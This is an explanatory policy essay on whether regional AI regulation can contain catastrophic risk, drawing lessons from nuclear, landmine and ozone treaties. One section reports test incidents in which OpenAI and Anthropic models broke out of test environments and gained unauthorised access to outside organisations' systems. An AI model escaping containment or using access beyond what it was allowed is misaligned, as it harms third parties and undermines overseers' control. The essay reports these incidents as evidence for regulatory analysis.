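# Can regulation contain catastrophic AI risk if the major powers do not share the same rules?

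## Why would one region's rules fail to contain catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a nuclear or pandemic disaster, either because people misuse it or lose control of it. Governments have begun to pass laws against this danger, each for its own territory. The European Union has the most detailed binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models. Many researchers and commentators conclude that a regional regulator such as the EU cannot contain the danger. If a model from California or Beijing helps someone make and release a pathogen, Europeans will fall ill regardless of what European law requires.

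### Frontier models and who builds them

The AI Act calls the technology at issue a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies or institutes that train them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and some laws use it as a threshold. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to train. Frontier models use far more operations than that. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026 would apply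 to models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

Few organisations can pay such sums. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and that the United States accounted for 59 notable models and China for 35. The gap in hardware is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

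Chinese AI models are close behind American ones, despite China's smaller share of the hardware. Stanford HAI put the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and developers ranked it above the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in a blind comparison of coding ability, The Next Web reported. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Most leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. This matters for regulators because a company can monitor the users of a model on its own servers and cut them off. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of an international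 expert report on AI safety.

### What harm on a nuclear scale would involve

That expert report, the International AI Safety Report (2026), is the work of more than 100 specialists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It says several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models can give such help. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Criminals already use general-purpose AI to write harmful code and find weaknesses in software, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) finished in the top 5% of teams at a major security competition.

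Both are cases of misuse, in which a person intends the harm. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, can happen without anyone intending harm. The AI Act calls dangers of this size systemic risks, and guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists four: biological attack, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation.

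### The argument step by step

People who doubt that regional rules can contain these dangers rarely set out their reasoning in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The worst harms cross borders. A pathogen, a self-spreading cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control would not stay in the country where it began.
2. A few countries host the developers of frontier models, and the region that makes the rules may not be among them.
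3. A regulator can bind only those who need something from its territory: premises, staff, computing centres or customers.
4. Developers who need none of these can carry on as before, and those who do need them can leave.
5. So the rules of one region cannot bring the global risk down far enough.

The argument depends heavily on the words "far enough". Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A rule that halves the risk at two of the five lowers the total to about 3.9%, and even a perfect rule for those two would leave about 3.0%. A regional rule can therefore reduce the risk without containing it, and the argument supports only the claim about containment. The reduction could also be lost if the other three developers hurry to exploit their rivals' restraint.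 If their own yearly risk rises from 1% to about 1.33%, that cancels the gain from halving the risk at the first two.

CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter from a French centre for AI safety, gives the standard argument. It says countries cannot effectively regulate AI just within their own borders, because no country has a monopoly on development, the risks are global, and governments that fear falling behind will hesitate to regulate strictly. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued in a September 2026 editorial that "unilateral regulation is inherently insufficient" and recommended a binding accord between Washington and Beijing, modelled on Cold War nuclear treaties. Bengio draws the same comparison in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* and says that every country has a rational interest in an agreement because each wants the other side to follow some rules. In July 2026, more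 than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

The philosopher Mathias Risse reaches a related conclusion about human rights. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, he argues that regulation serves human rights only where three conditions hold together. The regulator needs governance reach, the practical capacity to make and enforce rules over the main developers. It needs technological power, with a good part of frontier development and computing capacity within its jurisdiction. And it needs a commitment to rights that does not bend to the interests of the state or the market. In Risse's judgement, China has reach and power without the commitment, the United States has power but little governance,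 and the EU has the commitment without the power, a position he calls the "Brussels paradox".

Risse wrote these conditions for human rights, and they only partly apply to catastrophic risk. A government indifferent to privacy or free expression might still stop a company from training a dangerous model, so containment may not require the commitment to rights. Reach and power are necessary but not sufficient. China has both, according to Risse, but a Chinese rule would still leave American developers free to continue. Containment requires reach over every frontier developer, which no single government has.

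In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, argues that no jurisdiction can by itself limit what AI capabilities exist, because the methods are public, computing power is for sale, and researchers in dozens of countries are at work. He separates governing the development of ever more capable systems from governing how people use AI within a jurisdiction, in areas such as hiring, medicine and policing. People tend to merge the two, but he considers only the、second feasible for a single jurisdiction, and says it is already under way. He contrasts AI companies with banks, which need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model.

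Koonin's description of AI as a dispersed technology does not fit well with the figures on concentration. Even joint rules of the United States and China would leave gaps if hundreds of institutions can reach the frontier, but the two governments could cover nearly all frontier development if only a handful can. The evidence favours concentration in training. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters on rented machines, and Kimi K3 is 40 times that size. He also names no company that has moved to escape AI rules, and a developer that left the United States would be leaving the country with most of the world's AI hardware. His argument is stronger for what happens after training, since an open-weight model can spread to anyone within days of its release. The EU is poorly placed either way, because it hosts few of the institutions that could reach the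 frontier, whether there are a handful or hundreds.

The argument is only that one region's rules are not enough, and people who accept it disagree on what to do. The Standard calls for a treaty between the two powers. Risse wants Europe to invest in its own models and computing capacity. Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty would be futile. He wants the United States to stay ahead, under transparency rules, and to make narrow agreements on matters such as AI-designed biological weapons.

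### Use, sale and development

Koonin distinguishes between the use and development of AI but leaves out the market, where a regulator without developers of its own has most of its leverage. A rule may constrain how people use AI in a territory, which models a company may offer there, or what anyone develops anywhere, including models that no one ever sells. The argument that one region's rules would fail applies with very different strength to each kind of rule.

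One region's rules on how AI is used can work when the harm occurs within that region. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, or rating citizens by their behaviour, and the ban protects people in Europe even if other governments allow the practice. Harms of this kind are not catastrophic, though. A rule on use can make it harder for someone in Europe to plan an attack with AI, but it does not restrain an attacker elsewhere.

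Rules on which models a company may offer reach further, because a developer that wants European customers may have to change the model itself, and if it offers the same model worldwide, it may make the change for everyone. Risse thinks this works best where companies badly want to stay in the market and regulators can see the activity they are regulating, and he judges Europe's leverage over training to be "partial at best". This approach fails if the developer stays out of the European market, and it is weaker for open-weight models, which users in Europe can get from servers abroad.

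The argument is strongest against rules on development, partly because of timing. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that much AI law borrows from product regulation, in which duties begin when a product enters the market. But frontier developers first use their most capable systems internally, often with fewer safeguards and with access to code and computing resources that no customer would get. They use these systems to write software and help design the next generation of models, so decisions that no outsider sees shape the products they later sell.

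An incident made public in July 2026 showed that harm to outsiders can begin at this stage. OpenAI was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (Metz) reports that they were looking for information that would help them in the test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), citing the company's own investigation, reports that the main actor was a research model OpenAI used only internally. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

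Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, in cases dating back to April. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). One of the models was an internal research model. Another, Mythos 5, was available only to a limited number of approved partners, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* reports.

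None of this came near a catastrophe. The testers had asked the models to attack other targets. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test systems connected to the internet, and the internal research model stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. But a rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale could not have applied to the models that were not on sale. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

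Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that precede a model's sale or first use. Lawmakers can write rules that begin earlier, and California's law on frontier AI expressly covers internal use. Kwon and Casper report that it requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protection for employees who raise concerns. They also find that the law leaves key terms undefined and gives the state no independent way to check what companies report.

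A regulator's power over AI development depends on whether the developers, their staff and their machines are in its territory, so "regional" may not be quite the right name for the problem. California is a smaller jurisdiction than the EU, but Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. The state can therefore question their employees and penalise the companies before there is a product to keep off the market. It can't do the same to Moonshot, which is based in China.

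## How have treaties worked when major powers stayed outside?

The nuclear treaties that The Standard and Bengio cite as models for AI never covered every nuclear power. France and China stayed out of the most important one for 22 years, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Other arms treaties have taken effect without the United States, Russia or China. Some of these agreements changed what outsiders did, while others changed almost nothing. The reasons for this difference help show what a single region could achieve on AI.

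### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

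Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from passing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring them. In return, Article IV affirms every member's right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and know-how. Article VI obliges all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but sets no deadline or warhead limit. A state that gives up the bomb also gains some security, because its neighbours have made the same promise and inspectors check whether they keep it.

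The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A non-nuclear-weapon state signs an agreement with the agency and declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the operators' records against their own counts, weights and samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They watch for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

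Until the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went mostly to sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, hid a weapons programme from them, partly at a complex they were already visiting, and the agency learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors demand more information and visit undeclared places. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the basic agreement and the protocol in force at the end of 2024. Proving that a country hides nothing still takes a long time. The agency confirmed that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use in 2025, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad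 reports. For about 63 more states, it confirmed this only for declared material and had not finished checking for undeclared activity.

The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. All five let the IAEA inspect civil material and sites under voluntary agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, but nobody inspects their arsenals under the NPT. The treaty therefore restrains the states without the technology far more than those that lead in it. A European rule meant to contain frontier AI would instead have to restrain the two countries that lead.

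In 1946, the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity in the Baruch Plan. The plan was rejected by the Soviet Union, which saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from preventing more states from getting nuclear weapons (reviewed in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

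### The states that stayed out

France and China could have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as recognised nuclear powers. China denounced the treaty as a tool of the superpowers. France declined to sign but told the UN General Assembly that it would behave as if it had signed. Both joined in 1992.

Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have placed few limits on France's and China's own arsenals, so their absence mattered mainly because they could supply other countries with nuclear technology. In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, but gave up both deals after the United States, its ally, objected. France thus kept fairly close to the treaty's rules without being a member. China, however, helped Pakistan become a nuclear state. The US State Department concluded in a 1983 paper, since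 declassified, that China had assisted Pakistan's weapons programme.

India, Pakistan and Israel would have to give up their weapons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its cut-off date prevents them from joining as nuclear-weapon states. India has always objected to the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It exploded its first device in 1974, and Pakistan tested in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it probably had them by the time the treaty opened for signature. All three now let the IAEA inspect some civil facilities, so non-parties can accept part of the system without accepting its main rule.

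North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, IAEA measurements indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in 1993, a day before it was due to take effect, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X allows a state to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not accept North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, and the official total of 191 parties still includes it. The inspections worked in this case, but the response failed. The IAEA has to leave the response to governments and the UN Security Council, where each of the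 five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

### Why nine nuclear states and not twenty-five?

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine today: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union collapsed and sent the warheads on their soil to Russia.

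The treaty explains at most part of the gap between 25 and nine. Kennedy was warning the public to win support for a nuclear test ban, and his figure was closer to a count of countries that could build a bomb than to a forecast of how many would. Sweden, one of the most capable, had largely abandoned its plans by the time it signed. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which they might have put at risk by building their own bombs.

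South Korea and Taiwan show how hard it is to separate the effect of the NPT from that of American pressure. South Korea was exploring a nuclear weapon when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and it dropped the project after Washington threatened its alliance and its civil nuclear supplies. Taiwan ratified in 1970 but pursued secret work anyway. It stopped for good only in 1988, after a senior scientist in the programme informed the CIA and the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. American leverage stopped Taiwan when its legal promise had not, though the promise and the inspections gave Washington a standard to enforce.

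Statistical studies face a similar difficulty, because states that never wanted a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. A low rate of weapons programmes among members could therefore reflect who joined rather than any effect of the treaty. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to ratify. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that security guarantees from a nuclear-armed ally also made proliferation less likely. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting programmes. In his view, this is why sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases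 where they were imposed.

Together, these findings suggest that the NPT made cheating easier to notice and gave states some confidence about their neighbours, while the superpowers supplied most of the pressure on states that wavered. The treaty worked without France and China for two decades, but it probably could not have worked without both the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Control by exporters

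Article III of the NPT contains a second method, which works even on countries that have not joined the treaty. Members may not export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect the material. A buyer that refuses inspection has to find a seller outside the treaty.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed the weakness of leaving nuclear exports to each supplier's judgement. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The following year, seven exporters began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part from the start, 17 years before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined the group in 2004, and it now has 48 member governments.

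Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions of sale, and each government then grants or refuses licences under its own law. Since 1992 the main condition has been that a buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers must open all its nuclear activities to inspection, including any it developed itself. That year the group also added a list of items with both civil and nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools, because Iraq had bought many of them openly. The United States now uses export licences in a similar way to limit sales of AI chips.

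The method depends on nearly all the sellers taking part. Pakistan got around it with the help of A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought parts from European firms. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. Export controls slowed these programmes and made them more expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

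Powerful members can also win exceptions to the rules. In 2008 the United States urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its requirement of full inspection, and the group did so, although India had neither joined the NPT nor given up its nuclear weapons. Critics cited by Hatz see such arrangements as a club of advanced states that deepens the inequality between countries that have a technology and those that don't. This is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness, because countries that feel shut out have a reason to develop their own supply and may one day sell it.

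### Regions that banned nuclear weapons

The closest thing in arms control to a regional regulator is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in which a group of states bans the weapons from its own territory. Article VII of the NPT preserves the right to create one. Latin American and Caribbean states had already done so in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they opened for signature in 1967, and all 33 states of the region now belong. Members may not test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else store or deploy them on their soil. They must also accept IAEA inspections, as must members of the later zones in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Members of the Central Asian zone must accept the Additional Protocol too, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

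The members could not bind outsiders, so they wrote two protocols for outsiders to sign. Under Protocol I, countries that govern territories in the region (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands) agree to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, the five recognised nuclear powers agree to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All of these countries eventually ratified the protocols that applied to them. China and France accepted Protocol II in 1974, 18 years before they joined the NPT.

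A major power that rejects a global rule may still accept a narrow regional one, as the five recognised nuclear powers did with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. It helped that none of the five had much need to station nuclear weapons there or to threaten the region with them. Several attached declarations reserving some freedom to act, for instance if a member of the zone attacks them with another nuclear power's help. Compliance at the edges of the zone is also hard to check. In 2003 the British government acknowledged that ships in its 1982 Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges, but maintained that the ships had stayed out of the islands' territorial waters and so had not broken the treaty.

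The nuclear powers have been less willing to commit where a nuclear-weapon-free zone would constrain them. None of the five has ratified the protocol to the Southeast Asian treaty, whose zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their territorial waters. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia.

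Even in Latin America, the treaty's success depended partly on other political changes. Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programmes with possible military uses and stayed out of the zone's full obligations until 1994. By then, civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries, and the two had agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. They decided to accept limits largely between themselves, and the regional treaty gave them an established way to formalise that decision.

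The Treaty of Tlatelolco has kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean for more than half a century. It has not removed any warheads from other regions, and a large nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could still ruin harvests in Brazil.

### Two bans that the major powers refused

Some states have tried to outlaw a weapon without the most powerful countries that have it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which Canada did much to bring about, prohibits antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though many have needed extensions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

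Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored antipersonnel mines, and countries outside the treaty have changed their behavior too. The United States, which has not joined, has hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Legal trade in them between governments has nearly stopped. Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, estimated that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and has since put the figure below 50 million.

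Some of this happened for reasons other than the treaty. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. China and Russia destroyed many mines that were old or did not meet the standards of a weaker 1996 agreement they had accepted. Part of the fall in stocks also reflects better information. Still, many of America's closest allies had joined the treaty, which gave the United States a practical reason to do without mines, since its army plans to fight beside forces that may not use them.

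The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had much less effect on the states it was meant to constrain. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. Members may not develop, possess, use or host nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. More than 70 states have joined, but they include no NATO member and none of the nine nuclear-armed states. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. SIPRI reports that all nine continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025, and that most deployed new weapon systems.

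Supporters of the nuclear ban hope that it will make nuclear weapons shameful, as the Mine Ban Treaty did with mines. A few investors have responded, including the Dutch pension fund ABP, which decided in 2018 to sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. But the Mine Ban Treaty shrank the mine industry from the beginning, because France, Italy and the United Kingdom had all made or exported mines before they gave them up. No country that joined the nuclear ban had warheads to dismantle. Mines are also a minor weapon for a large modern army, whereas the nuclear powers regard their arsenals as the last guarantee of their survival.

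### When outsiders drive members away

Russia is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, and it laid antipersonnel mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. Its neighbours began to question why they should do without them. Five countries bordering Russia then left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. Norway is now the only NATO member bordering Russia that remains in the treaty.

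Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out must stay until the war ends. These rules did not keep Ukraine bound in practice. About 160 states remain members, most of them far from Russia, and they are still clearing mined land.

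The conduct of a country outside New START also helped end the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. The 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, after failing for years. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.

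Putin then offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which had never been a party to New START. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wrote that China had gone from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020 and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030. China refused to negotiate, saying its forces were not on the same scale as those of the US and Russia. Its arsenal is still by far the smallest of the three, but it was growing fast enough to make Washington doubt the value of a limit on only the US and Russia.

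In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and pledged dialogue on nuclear risks, as Hilotin (2026) reports in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. They set no timetable and did not agree on a successor to New START.

The NPT is also under strain, though mostly because of its own members. Its parties meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the main cause was a dispute over a paragraph on Iran's breaches of its obligations. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews.

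Iran is a party to the NPT, but the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Trump called the attack an effort to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that Iran had not let inspectors into sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025. Iran says that its programme is civilian and that the attacks broke international law. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not come under attack, so other governments could conclude that a bomb would protect them better than the treaty does.

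The negotiators had already weakened the draft in the hope of agreement. The final draft no longer called for a successor to New START, a moratorium on making material for bombs or human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The failure had no legal effect, since members agreed in 1995 that the treaty should continue indefinitely and their obligations do not depend on the success of review conferences. But it could weaken the treaty over time. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected their own promises, they could not assume that others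 would keep theirs.

### Trade with outsiders in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with outsiders differently, by putting countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were released from refrigerators, spray cans and foams and were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A country that kept making CFCs would damage the ozone layer for everyone, and it could also take over the business that members gave up. Such a shift in business is an example of displacement, in which risky activity moves to places that a rule does not cover.

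Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties one year after the protocol took effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also had to ban imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out could still trade as if it had joined if it showed that it met the same limits.

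Each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay outside. Suppose a country would have to spend $10 million a year to replace CFCs and earns $40 million a year from exporting refrigerators. If members buy a tenth of its exports, staying out costs it $4 million a year in lost sales, so it will probably stay out. Once members buy more than a quarter, staying out costs more than $10 million, and joining is cheaper.

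Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol to start with a large membership. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States, the largest producer, favoured strict limits, and the chemical company DuPont expected to sell substitutes. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the treaty's success to its restrictions on trade with non-members, and notes that members hardly ever had to apply them because almost every country joined.

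China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed to a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. Because the protocol combined this help with the threat of trade restrictions on non-members, it is difficult to say how well the threat would have worked alone. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

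Some producers have still cheated, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned type, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

### When rules worked despite non-parties

Outside countries changed their conduct most when members controlled something the outsiders needed. Montreal Protocol members controlled a market, and Nuclear Suppliers Group members controlled equipment and fuel. In both cases the members, including the United States, held most of the world's supply or demand before they pressured outsiders. These treaties include no clear example of a region using its own market to force the leading powers to change. The closest is the influence of America's allies on its use of landmines,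 which worked more through military cooperation and reputation than through trade.

Compliance was also more common when it required little of the outsider. France could promise to act like a member of the NPT because the treaty did not limit its arsenal, and the nuclear powers gave Latin America assurances that they had few reasons to break. The same governments refused when a rule restricted weapons they considered vital. If the United States and China come to see frontier AI as they see their nuclear forces, they will probably also refuse rules they had no part in making, though they may be more willing to accept narrower requests.

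Treaty members must be able to tolerate what outsiders keep doing. Most parties to the Mine Ban Treaty can, because Russian mines do not threaten them, but Finland and the Baltic states decided that they could not. Europe gives up little by restraining frontier AI developers because it hosts few of them, so its rules should be easier to sustain than a limit that the United States or China imposed on itself. The pressure on Europe would grow if its governments came to believe that their security depended on matching those two countries.

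How well a treaty works without the major powers depends on the type of harm as much as on the politics. Clearing a minefield in Cambodia protects the people who live beside it, whatever Russia does, and each tonne of CFCs that a country gives up leaves a little more ozone. In such cases, a treaty provides some protection even if some countries stay out. Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone gives its members less protection against the worst case, because the effects of a large nuclear war would reach them anyway. Catastrophic AI risk is closer to nuclear war in this respect than to landmines or ozone loss.

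## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the comparison to hold?

Nuclear controls depended on politics, but also on facts about the technology that made it easier to control. A bomb needs a material that few countries can make and that inspectors can weigh, governments own all the bombs, and the world has known since August 1945 what one does to a city. AI differs on most of these points. Some of the differences make one region's rules weaker than they would be for nuclear weapons, and others make them stronger.

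### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, security strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within one country. On early development, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead. The works on safety rules within one country give the most reason for hope. Nuclear regulators make plant operators show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, and a government could ask the same of AI developers without any treaty.

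Her main finding is that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry between states, learn which approaches failed, and see that serious people once considered very ambitious plans. They can also learn from the differences. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium, and this problem has led other researchers to look at chips instead.

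This finding partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. She included only those that use a nuclear case or theory to derive lessons, so her sample leans towards people who already found the comparison useful. Her finding is also about how the comparison helps people think. As she acknowledges, copying a nuclear control requires a closer resemblance between AI and nuclear technology.

### Does AI have a scarce ingredient?

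Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear model altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

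Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this control will last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Trained models are software, and companies often profit from distributing them widely. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA would be a strict example to follow, since a company needs its permission even to test a new drug on people.

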